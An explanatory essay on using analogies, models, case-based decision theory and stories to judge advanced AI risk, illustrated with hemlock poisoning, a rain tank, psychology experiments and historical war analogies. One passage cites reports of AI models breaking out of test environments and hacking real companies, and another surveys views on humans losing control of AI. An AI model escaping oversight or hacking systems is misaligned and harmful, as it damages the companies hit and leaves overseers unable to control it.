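# Analogies, models and stories in judging the risks of advanced AI

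## What are analogies, models and stories, and why do judgements of AI risk depend on them?

People use analogies, models and stories to judge things that nobody has yet seen. An analogy applies what is known about an older case to a new one. A model sets out quantities and the relations between them, so that people can work out what follows. A story describes particular events in order, with people or machines acting for reasons. Engineers, generals and insurers use all three. Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them unusually heavily, because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet.

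The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that AI already surpasses human experts in certain domains. It includes AI that outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, which many people call superintelligence, only as one of five possible futures for 2030. As late as November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Nobody has yet seen such a system run a laboratory or an army, so nobody can count how often that ends badly. Anyone forecasting its effects has to rely on earlier technologies, a theory of how such systems would behave, or imagination.

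### Two ways to predict a death

Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher known for his warnings about AI, wrote the blog post *Whence Your Abstractions?* during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how AI would develop. The post contrasts two forecasters predicting what will happen to Socrates, who has been sentenced to drink hemlock. One reasons that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died. The other has never seen anyone drink hemlock but knows some biochemistry, and reasons that a poison in the plant, coniine, will block the nerve signals to Socrates' breathing muscles and suffocate him.

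The argument from the earlier drinkers is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of such an argument. A source case S resembles a target case T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. Here the earlier drinkers are the source, Socrates is the target and Q is death. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so an analogy can support its conclusion but cannot prove it. The support may be strong, or just enough to make the conclusion worth investigating.

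The biochemist's reasoning becomes a model once somebody puts in the quantities. A model here is an explicit set of quantities and relations from which a prediction follows, so that one can trace how changing an assumption changes the answer. *Acute Intoxication With Poison Hemlock (Conium maculatum)* (Nunes, Pina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toxic dose of coniine, the poison in hemlock, is about 60 milligrams and the fatal dose is 150 to 300. Coniine first stimulates and then blocks the receptors through which nerves drive the muscles, so weakness turns into paralysis and breathing stops. If Socrates had drunk 30 milligrams instead of 300, the model predicts that he would have lived. He may well also have survived the full dose on a mechanical ventilator, which does the work of the paralysed muscles. The analogy with earlier hemlock drinkers can't account for the effect of a ventilator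 unless some of them had one.

This model treats Socrates as a body with a dose in it and leaves out that he was seventy years old and a philosopher. This is abstraction, which means keeping some features of a thing and dropping the rest so that different things can be compared. Philosophers distinguish it from idealisation, which adds something known to be false, such as the frictionless ice rink in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, or a single fatal dose for every human body. The analogy also abstracts, because "people who drink hemlock" keeps only the species and the drink.

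Plato, Socrates' pupil, wrote a story of the same death. In it, Socrates drinks the poison, walks about until his legs grow heavy, lies down, and goes cold from the feet upwards. A story need not be fiction, and it can include information that a count of deaths would not, such as the order of events.

A scenario is a detailed account of one way that events could unfold. The Government Office for Science writes scenarios so that officials can test policies against several futures, and it attaches no likelihoods to them. For its first set, in 2023, it picked five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Because the experts chose the five partly for their variety, the selection gives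 no reason to assign each a one-in-five chance.

### Which cases count as alike

How much to trust an analogy depends on the kind of similarity it rests on. Surface similarity is likeness in appearance or setting. Structural similarity is likeness in the relations, especially causal ones, that produce the outcome. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a structural similarity, in which the same system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things look alike.

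Hemlock shows how much surface resemblance can differ from structural resemblance. *The killer of Socrates* (Hotti and Rischer, 2017) recounts that people have mistaken hemlock's leaves for parsley and its roots for parsnip, both of which are food. Aloes look nothing like hemlock and belong to a different family, yet several contain coniine, hemlock's poison, or close chemical relatives of it. One aloe used as a herbal medicine in rural Africa has killed some people who took it, and researchers who tested its extract reported symptoms like those of hemlock poisoning. A forecaster who judged these plants by how much they look like hemlock would wrongly treat parsley as dangerous and the aloe as safe.

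Nunes and colleagues, physicians in Faro, Portugal, met the problem when they treated a man and a woman in their thirties who had eaten hemlock from their garden. Local people had told the first responders that the plant was *Oenanthe crocata*, a relative of hemlock that the physicians call water hemlock. It is also very poisonous, but its toxin acts on a different system of nerve signals. The hospital relied on this mistaken identification for the first hours, until photographs of the plant and its root arrived.

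A forecaster can also draw on many source cases at once. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone counts as relevantly like the new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose 95 of 100 earlier hemlock drinkers had died. The base rate would be 95%, a sensible starting estimate for Socrates. But the base rate depends on which earlier drinkers the forecaster counts. Death was presumably close to certain for prisoners whose executioner had mixed the cup to kill them. It is less certain for hospital patients. Both patients in Faro recovered completely, as did patients in several other published cases, including some who had probably swallowed a fatal dose and needed a ventilator. Socrates belongs to both "prisoners in Athens" and "people who swallow hemlock", and the two classes have different base rates.

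Forecasters take the outside view when they judge a case by the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. In the example, the outside view relies on what happened to earlier drinkers, and the inside view relies on how coniine acts on the nerves. The two views can overlap, since anyone who narrows the class to "drinkers without a ventilator" has already used some physiology to define it. Yudkowsky raised this objection to reference classes in general, arguing that one should ask how the set of cases was chosen.

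His example is a little loaded, as one reader complained at the time. It compares what a five-year-old might say about hemlock with what a college graduate might say. Another reader asked how much anyone really knows about the underlying mechanics of what they are forecasting. That question has some force here, because chemists isolated coniine, the poison in hemlock, only in 1826 and established its structure in 1881, according to Hotti and Rischer. For more than two thousand years after Socrates, the record of earlier deaths was the better basis for a forecast, because nobody understood the mechanics well enough to forecast from them.

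### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Forecasts have to change as evidence comes in, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence E and hypothesis H,

likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose that 100 patients have each eaten an unknown wild plant, which for 20 of them was hemlock. (These numbers are invented too.) Their relatives bring in what is left of the plants, and the doctors look for purple spots on the stem, which are typical of hemlock. They see spots in 90% of the hemlock cases and, because of bruising or bad light, in 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9. This means they see spots in 18 of the 20 hemlock cases and 8 of the other 80. Seeing spots therefore raises the probability that a patient has eaten hemlock from 20% to 18/26,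 or about 69%. The calculation is shorter with odds, since multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives 9 to 4.

Suppose the doctors have no plant to look at, but the patient is having a violent seizure. Both patients in Faro had seizures, and the woman's lasted an hour. But if the other plants cause seizures just as often, the ratio is 1 and the probability of hemlock stays at 20%. The formula does not take into account how alarming the evidence is. Evidence that is more probable if the hypothesis is false has a ratio below 1 and lowers the probability.

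Single cases raise a further difficulty because people use them to support two different kinds of claim. An existence claim is that something can happen, and a rate claim is about how often it does. The woman in Faro went home well on her eighth day in hospital. That one case shows that a person can survive severe hemlock poisoning, which refutes the claim that hemlock always kills. But neither her case nor a large collection of similar reports would give a survival rate, because that requires knowing how many people ate the plant. Nunes and colleagues remark that most of the literature on the plant's effects in humans consists of clinical cases like theirs, and doctors write up the patients who reach them. Somebody who feels sick for an hour and stays at home never enters the literature, and somebody who dies far from help may not either.

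*The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, mentions reports of advanced AI models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. If the reports are accurate, this can happen. We would need to know how many tests there were, and what the models did in the rest of them, to learn how often it happens.

Models can also be limited to existence claims. Ecologists' early equations for predators and prey imitate how populations grow faster and then slower, but they describe no actual population accurately. Philosophers say such a model offers a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows a way something could happen but not whether it does happen that way, or how often.

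### What is in dispute

The dispute over advanced AI is largely about economics and control. The economic question is whether transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, is coming, and how fast the change would be. The control question is whether AI systems could come to act without anyone being able to correct them or shut them down.

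In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarises the most dramatic view of AI's economic effects. On this view, AI systems would do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, and the resulting feedback loop would soon produce machines far more capable than any human. These machines would transform the world very shortly after they arrived, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so. Sceptics doubt the speed of this change, its scale, or both.

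Views on whether people could lose control of AI are just as far apart. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligent AI, if humanity built it with current methods and understanding, "would go catastrophically wrong". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international assessment of the research. Computer Weekly reported from the same assessment that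 there was too little evidence to determine when or how AI systems might become capable of causing a loss of control.

People who worry about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it both use analogies, models and stories. Sceptics compare AI to electricity, which took decades to have its full effect. People who expect enormous effects freely use the term "transformative AI", which contains an analogy with the industrial revolution. The loop in which AI builds better AI becomes a model once someone writes down how much each generation speeds up the next. Hanson, who doubted Yudkowsky's picture of that loop, took his own abstractions from economists' work on growth. In one story, machines escape their makers' control. In another, fear of such machines leads to rules that favour a few large companies, which end up deciding what everybody reads.

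## How does predicting from past cases differ from predicting with a model?

People who predict from past cases expect a new case to turn out as similar ones did, while those who use a model assume that a relation between quantities will hold in the new case and work out the outcome from it. The choice of method can affect whether a forecast ever includes something that hasn't happened before, which matters for advanced AI because it may have no close precedent.

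### When likeness counts as evidence

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine, like morphine, might also dull pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy.

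In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments like Schaumann's in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the two cases, here the chemical structure and the curling tail. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case, such as whatever links the curling tail to pain relief in an animal given morphine. Schaumann needed both kinds, because if an impurity in the morphine had been curling the tails, he could have learned nothing about pain relief from seeing the same curl with meperidine.

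Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that the cases have some observable likeness and no known difference in anything essential to the source. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a flowing fluid. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, so by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that the quantity of heat can change.

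The encyclopedia's entry treats these conditions as broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the attraction to pointed metal, only that they went together, and he asked for an experiment to test the prediction.

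A long list of similarities can also provide very little evidence. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons. John Stuart Mill apparently rejected the argument because we know too little about which properties matter for life. Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so this similarity weakens the argument, and ancient Mars is the better candidate.

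The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore starts from the vertical relations. His first condition is that the source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. His second is that there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Suppose a hospital patient has drunk the same dose of hemlock as Socrates but is on a ventilator. It doesn't matter that the patient is a plumber rather than a philosopher, but the ventilator is a critical difference that outweighs everything the two have in common.

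Nobody has turned such judgements into a general rule for valid analogies, and Bartha (2020) accepts the philosopher John Norton's view that no universal formal scheme exists. People have to know something about the subject to tell which similarities are relevant, so even a forecaster who relies on past cases needs some idea of how things work.

### A formula for learning from cases

One can still write down precisely what people do with their past cases once they have judged how similar each one is. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) did this in their case-based decision theory. It values an act by adding up the results of choosing that act in the past, and gives each result a weight according to how similar the past problem was to the present one:

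U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

Here p is the present problem, q is a past problem in which the person chose act a, and r is the result. The function u measures how good the result was, s measures how similar the two problems are, and the sum runs over every remembered case of choosing a. The person picks the act with the highest total. Unlike expected utility, the standard theory of choice, the formula requires no probabilities and no list of possible states of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler meant it for situations in which nobody could draw up such a list.

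Because the formula adds, it favours whatever a person has done often. Suppose a traveller has taken the bus ten times, with a result worth 1 each time, and the train once, with a result worth 5. If all the trips were equally similar to the next one, with a weight of 1, the bus scores 10 and the train 5. Dividing by the total weight removes this advantage:

V(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r) / Σ s(p, q)

The train wins by 5 to 1 on the average, but its score comes from a single journey. Neither the sum nor the average is obviously the right measure. An act can have a high sum just because it is familiar, and a high average because of one lucky trip.

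A result worth zero is at the person's aspiration level, where it counts neither for nor against an act. Someone whose bus trips have all been slightly better than that will keep taking the bus and never try anything else. An untried act has no cases to add up, so its total is zero, however good or disastrous it would be. The averaged version gives it no value, because that would mean dividing by zero. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) extended the theory to count experience with similar acts, which helps with a new train line but less with an act that resembles nothing in memory.

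### Three storms and a water tank

The averaged formula also works for plain forecasting if you replace the value of each result with a measured outcome. Suppose a householder collects rain from her roof in a straight-sided tank and has records of three storms.

| Storm | Rainfall (cm) | Rise in the tank (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2.5 | 5 |
| C | 4.5 | 9 |

A fourth storm is coming. She has no rainfall forecast yet, so she goes by the season and the wind, which remind her most of storm A. She gives A a weight of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and predicts a rise of

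0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 cm.

If the storm had reminded her of C instead and she had reversed the weights, she would have predicted 7.1 cm. Her forecast would have almost doubled, even though the records were the same, only because she had changed her mind about what the storm was like. If she had kept the original weights but used only the closest case, she would have predicted 2 cm.

Then the weather service forecasts 10 cm of rain, more than twice as much as in any storm on her list. C is now clearly the nearest case, but even if she gives it all the weight, she predicts a rise of only 9 cm. No other weights give a higher prediction, because an average with weights of zero or more can't be higher than the largest number in it, or lower than the smallest. So she can't predict a record rise, whatever she knows about the storm. Similarly, someone who estimated the effect of AI on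 economic growth by averaging the effects of steam, electricity and computers could not get an estimate above the largest of the three, even if facts about AI changed the weights.

The householder could also use a model. In all three storms the tank rose by twice the rainfall, so the model "outcome is twice the cause" predicts a rise of 20 cm for 10 cm of rain. This assumes that the relation still holds at 10 cm, where she has never tested it. If the tank has only 15 cm of room left, it will overflow. The gutters may not be able to carry that much rain either. Her records don't show these problems because none of the three storms was heavy enough to cause them.

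The records don't even single out doubling as the right relation. Writing c for the rainfall, the equation

rise = 2c + 0.02 × (c − 1)(c − 2.5)(c − 4.5)

fits all three storms perfectly as well, since the added term is zero at each of them. At 10 cm, though, it predicts a rise of about 27.4 cm. Anyone can invent more such equations and get almost any prediction for the fourth storm.

The roof has twice the area of the tank, so a centimetre of rain on the roof makes two centimetres in the tank. This relation, which is not in the table, is the reason to favour doubling. It is a vertical relation in Hesse's sense, and without it the model's only support would be its fit to three points. Likewise, a model in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next can predict growth that no economy has had. That prediction depends on the relation holding for generations of AI that nobody has built.

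### Models used as cases

The two methods are less separate than the example suggests. Suppose the householder had recorded how far the tank rose for each centimetre of rain. Her three entries would all be 2, so any weighted average of them would also be 2, and she would predict a rise of 20 cm for 10 cm of rain. She would still be averaging past cases, and the average would still lie within the range of her entries. But by choosing to record that ratio, she would already be using the model's assumption that the tank rises in proportion to the rain.

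The two methods also overlap when people use a model as a case for comparison. In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) asked why economists go on learning from models whose assumptions they know to be false. Their answer, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014, is that economists often use a model as a "theoretical case" rather than a general rule. Someone works out the outcome of an imaginary case by logic, and other people can then compare real situations with it.

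One of their examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will not pay much for any of them, and under some assumptions the market collapses completely. This is false of most used-car markets if it is read as a general rule, but it can also be read as a case in which certain idealised traders, with certain information, behaved in a certain way. An economist worried about some other market then has to judge how closely its traders resemble Akerlof's.

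The difference shows most clearly when an experiment contradicts a model. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the theory predicts that the first player will offer the smallest possible amount and the second will accept it. Real players behaved differently in experiments. Someone who treated the theory as a rule would conclude that this result refuted it or at least narrowed its scope. Gilboa and colleagues would keep both the theory and the experiment as cases. They would then judge which of the two a real negotiation resembled more, considering the people involved, the amount of money and the time they had to decide.

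A model used in this way may work better because it is unrealistic. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, able workers choose long schooling because it shows employers that they are able. A student who knows the model can work out why a lawyer new to town might sign a five-year lease when a six-month one is available at the same rate. The longer lease suggests that the lawyer is good, because only a good lawyer can expect to earn enough to make the commitment worthwhile. The student might even work out why a peacock has such a heavy tail. Adding scholarships, different kinds of college and students who enrol out of boredom would make the model more accurate about education, but it would also make it much harder to see how the model applies to the lawyer and the peacock.

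Gilboa and colleagues write that, in the case-based approach, "models cannot be wrong", because citing a case doesn't involve a general claim. But a forecast has to be capable of being wrong. They point out that reasoning from cases becomes testable once somebody commits to a measure of similarity and a way of turning it into a prediction. Economic theorists usually leave that step to their readers, but statisticians have methods for it, such as kernel estimation, which gives nearby data points more weight, and nearest-neighbour methods, which use only the closest ones. The householder's forecast of 3.6 cm was testable because she had written down her weights.

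Gilboa and colleagues concede in a footnote that theoretical cases differ from storms in another way. A new storm would give the householder more evidence, but working through Akerlof's model a second time gives no one new reason to believe its conclusion. They also say that their account of how economists think rests on their own impressions of the profession over several decades, and they don't claim that economists ought to work this way.

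The argument is persuasive as a description of how people apply models. If the householder's neighbour wants to use the doubling rule, he has to judge whether his roof and tank are enough like hers, and he can't settle that with an equation. But he can still get an answer of 20 cm from the rule, which he could never get by averaging the recorded rises. The two uses also call for different criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, who holds that we should judge an analogy by how alike its source and target are, and a model by how well it interprets the data about the thing it models. Someone who presents a model as a prediction, then defends it as only a helpful comparison when the prediction fails, avoids both tests.

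### Do people choose by similarity?

Apart from field tests of forecasting from several cases, most of the direct evidence on case-based choice comes from laboratories. In *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017) found a way to measure the similarity weights. They asked 53 students in Rotterdam to choose between two bets. One paid according to the next month's change in house prices in South Holland, and the other according to the price of flats in North Brabant. Before each choice, the students saw how other kinds of property had done in the past, and the researchers varied one past result until a student was indifferent between the bets. If raising one result by 2 percentage points affects the choice as much as raising another by 4, the first has twice the weight.

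Students weighted the past cases sensibly. Good results for houses in North Holland made them more inclined to bet on houses in South Holland, and good results for flats in Utrecht made them more inclined to bet on flats in North Brabant. Houses in Limburg had something in common with both bets, because they were the same type of building as the first and Limburg borders North Brabant. On the whole, students treated good results in Limburg as rather weak evidence for the North Brabant flats, so location mattered more to them than the type of building.

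One of the formula's predictions failed. The formula adds up a separate contribution from each case, so the weight of a case should not depend on which other cases a person has in mind. But the students gave houses in Limburg less weight when betting on flats if they could also see the figures for flats in Utrecht. Bleichrodt and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a house no longer seems a good guide to flats when people can compare it with an actual flat. In a second experiment, with 23 students and cases that were easier to classify, all the predictions held.

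These results show that the formula can describe such choices, but not that it describes them better than expected utility does. Bleichrodt and colleagues could not make that comparison because it was unclear which possible states expected utility should include for these bets. They cite three other studies in which case-based theory fitted the data better than some alternatives did, but one of these studies used weak alternatives, random choice and a very simple rule of thumb.

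A harder test is to give people cases that are connected. In March 2014, 226 people at the University of East Anglia saw two game boards, one blue and one yellow, each with 100 closed boxes. Either 10 or 30 of the boxes on each board were worth £20, and the rest were worth nothing. Each participant watched five boxes being opened on each board and then put a price on the chance to play one of the boards. Some participants knew that the two boards were of the same type, so a win on blue was equally strong evidence that yellow had 30 winning boxes. Others knew that exactly one board had 30 winning boxes, so a win on blue was evidence that yellow had only 10. For a third group, the boards were independent.

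The case-based formula can't represent bad news of this kind. Similarity weights are never negative, so a win on the other board can only count in favour or not at all. The experimenters expected people to give too much weight to the board they were pricing, as the formula implies, but found no significant evidence that they did. When the boards were of the same type, people's prices rose with the total number of wins on both, as they should.

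When the boards were opposites, participants set the wrong prices, though not in the way the experimenters had predicted. A play was worth £5.78 on average to someone who had seen two wins on the board on offer and none on the other, and £2.23 with the wins the other way round. Yet the median price was lower in the first situation than in the second. When the experimenters asked only about the chance of winning, the answers moved in the right direction. The participants seem to have understood the connection between the boards but failed to use it when setting a price, perhaps because doing both at once was too difficult. The experimenters took their results as weak evidence against case-based theory.

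An earlier experiment by the economists Charness and Levin fit the formula better. A hidden random event determined the contents of two urns, so that a win from one made a win from the other more likely. They set the odds so that people who won on the left urn should have switched to the right one, and people who lost should have stayed. Participants tended to do the reverse, as the formula predicts for someone who counts a win as a good result for the left urn and draws no conclusion about the right.

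Forecasters, like gamblers, need to account for connections between cases, because two records may describe the same event. Suppose the householder copies her neighbour's notes into her own and doesn't notice that storm A is now on the list twice. If she keeps her original weights, her prediction falls from 3.6 cm to 3.0 cm, although she has learned nothing new about the weather. News reports that draw on the same press agency create the same problem on a larger scale. In experiments with overlapping information, many people formed the wrong beliefs even though they could do the necessary arithmetic. Their beliefs changed considerably when the researchers drew their attention to the underlying independent pieces of information.

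## Why does one familiar story come to mind, and what does it do to a decision?

The formula for learning from cases adds up every case a person remembers, but people have little control over which cases those are. They mostly remember cases that look like the new one, and among those they tend to remember the unusual ones. They often fail to recall a case that works the same way but looks different, so they can't weigh it.

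### What brings a case to mind

Suppose a patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove, and rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people normally think of this. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Gick and Holyoak gave people a story about soldiers who converge on a fort before giving them the problem. About 30% solved it, and about 75% did when the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant. Many people had remembered the story and were able to use it, but hadn't thought to do so.

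A later researcher, Keane, tried the same problem with a story about a surgeon. This story came to mind much more often than the army story, although people could apply either equally well once they had it in front of them.

Gentner and colleagues wanted to distinguish the kind of similarity that brings a case to mind from the kind that makes it a good guide. In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 short stories mixed in with 12 others. In one of the 20, a hawk named Karla sees a hunter with featherless arrows. He shoots at her and misses. She realises he wants her feathers and gives him a few, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later, the students read 20 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that each one reminded them of.

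Each student read one of four sequels to Karla. In the first, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman after he shoots at her and misses, so both the characters and the plot match those in Karla. The second has the same plot, but the characters are countries. Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack and sells its neighbour some of its excellent computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. The third has the eagle and the sportsman but a different plot. She gives him the feathers first, in return for a promise of safety, and he kills her with a bolt fitted with them. The fourth tells this unhappy version with countries and computers.

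Other participants saw the stories in pairs and rated how sound each match was, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other. Another group rated how similar the stories were.

| What the new story shared with the old one, besides similar events | Old stories recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
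| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Similar characters strongly affected which stories the students recalled, while a similar plot had almost no effect. When the students judged how sound a match was, plot mattered a great deal and characters hardly at all. Across all 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between how sound a match seemed and how often it came to mind was 0.008, practically zero. The students recognised a good analogy when they saw both stories, but rarely thought of the other story when they saw only one.

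A fourth experiment showed that the students had noticed and stored the plots but did not retrieve them, because people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by plot. In a third experiment, some of the new stories shared only the type of character with the old ones. For example, a story about two small countries and a warlike neighbour was followed by one about three countries competing for tourists. New stories of this kind brought the old one to mind 17% of the time, compared with 7% for stories with the same plot but different characters.

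Plot is sometimes a stronger cue. In the first experiment, with 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stories that shared only the plot prompted recall 44% of the time, compared with 25% for stories that shared neither plot nor characters. Stories with similar characters still prompted more recall, at 78%.

Expertise seems to help people reject a bad match more than it helps them find a good one. In a study by the psychologist Laura Novick, expert mathematicians and novices both often began by recalling an earlier problem that only looked like the new one, but the experts dropped it sooner. People without that expertise may not notice that a match is bad. A study by Reed found that people sometimes rated a problem that looked similar but had a different solution as more useful than one with the same solution.

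Retrieving cases by their appearance is reasonable, since things that look alike often work alike, and comparing the causal structure of every case one knows would take far too long. Gentner and colleagues model memory as a two-stage search, which they call "Many are called but few are chosen". A quick search finds candidates, and a slower comparison picks among them. This works well unless the right case looks so unlike the new one that the quick search misses it.

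### The unusual case and the good story

The cases people remember are often extreme. The psychologists Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson showed this in three studies in *The least likely of times* (2005). They asked some participants to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances. But the people who were free to recall any instance made extreme forecasts of how they would feel the next time, while those who knew their example was unusual did not.

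People were forecasting their own feelings, so the result doesn't directly show how anyone predicts wars or technologies. If it does carry over, people can remember the extreme case and still escape its influence if they realise that it came to mind because it was extreme.

A single case can also outweigh much better evidence because it comes with an explanation. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) describes a hit-and-run accident in light too poor for anyone to be sure of the taxi's colour. If people are told that 90% of accidents involve blue taxis because 90% of the town's taxis are blue, they often ignore this when judging whether a blue taxi was responsible. They take the figure into account if they are told instead that the blue company hires bad drivers and doesn't train them.

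The base rate matters equally in both versions. Suppose a witness says the taxi was green, and witnesses in such light are right 80% of the time (an invented figure). Out of 100 accidents, 10 involve green taxis, and witnesses correctly call 8 of these green. The other 90 involve blue taxis, and witnesses wrongly call 18 of those green. So when a witness says "green", the chance that the taxi was green is 8/26, or about 31%. Someone who ignored the base rate would put it at 80%.

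People can also go wrong by making up a story where there is none. Suppose that 80% of people dream in colour and that this has nothing to do with whom they choose as a partner. Both partners dream in colour in 64% of couples and neither does in 4%, so the partners match in 68%. If you learn that a woman dreams in colour, the chance that her partner does too is still 80%. But people who had heard that 68% of couples match tended to give that figure instead. Dawes suggests that they did so because it is easy to imagine that people seek partners like themselves.

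His most serious example comes from therapy. Some clinicians had written that it was unethical not to look for childhood abuse by a satanic cult, or at least incestuous abuse, in patients with eating disorders or a poor self-image. The story is compelling, since anyone who had been through such abuse would presumably be distressed. But whatever the story, the probability of a cause A given a symptom B can't exceed a certain limit:

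P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If one person in 100,000 had grown up in such a cult and one in 20 had an eating disorder, then at most one in 5,000 patients with an eating disorder could have grown up in a cult. These numbers are only for illustration, and Dawes thought the true number of cult victims might be zero.

Dawes admits that he is oversimplifying. People readily choose a medical treatment because it succeeds twice as often as another, even when they don't know how either works. Other researchers have argued that people neglect base rates less than is claimed, or that they don't neglect them in some settings. Dawes's examples show that a causal story can make people use a number they would otherwise ignore, but not how often people ignore such numbers in ordinary life.

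### When an irrelevant likeness changes the answer

Remembering an irrelevant case does no harm if the person recognizes that it is irrelevant. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether people recognize this in three studies, published as *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included a comparison with a current professional in the same position, even though the comparison had no bearing on the player's ability. Coaches judge players as part of their job, so experience evidently wasn't enough to prevent the effect.

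In the third study, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. Gilovich had included irrelevant similarities to either the Second World War or Vietnam in the description, and these influenced what the students recommended. The samples were small, and students have less reason to be careful about an imaginary crisis than ministers have about a real one. But the design has an advantage over any historical case. Because Gilovich chose the similarities, the students could not have picked an analogy to suit a policy they already favoured.

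### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to commit 100,000 American troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it, and three colleagues attacked his arguments in turn. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him anyway.

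In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Khong (1992) treats Lodge's remark as an ordinary argument by analogy. Munich and Vietnam share one feature, Western indolence, and a world war followed Munich, so Lodge infers that one would follow Vietnam too.

Lodge's argument doesn't explain why indolence at Munich led to war. Hesse and Bartha thought an analogy needs that kind of link, called a vertical relation. Munich led to war partly because Hitler wanted more territory and had one of the strongest armies in Europe. North Vietnam had no such army, though a defender of Lodge could have answered that its allies, China and the Soviet Union, did. The argument therefore depends on what those allies wanted, which we can't learn from Munich.

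Some historical analogies rest on much less. Early in the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson feared that a quarrel with Britain over American rights at sea would end in war, as a similar quarrel had under President James Madison in 1812. He noted that he and Madison were the only two Princeton men to have become president. The shipping dispute was a relevant similarity, but their shared university was an irrelevant detail, like the species of Karla the hawk.

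Khong's opening chapter also shows how leaders kept drawing lessons from the most recent disaster. British and French leaders thought their countries had stumbled into war in 1914 through overreaction and rigid diplomacy, so in the 1930s they were conciliatory towards Germany. Many Americans believed bankers, arms dealers or British propaganda had tricked their country into the war in 1917, and between 1935 and 1939 Congress passed four neutrality acts to prevent a repeat. After Munich, leaders drew the opposite lesson. President Harry Truman had considered Korea unimportant to American security, but when the North invaded the South in 1950, he compared the invasion with the aggression of the 1930s and changed his mind.

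When the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, saw him as another Hitler. Eden had understood the real Hitler better than most, which may be why the comparison came to him so quickly. It helped convince him that Britain and France had to respond with force. President Dwight Eisenhower did not accept the comparison, and American pressure made both countries withdraw from Egypt.

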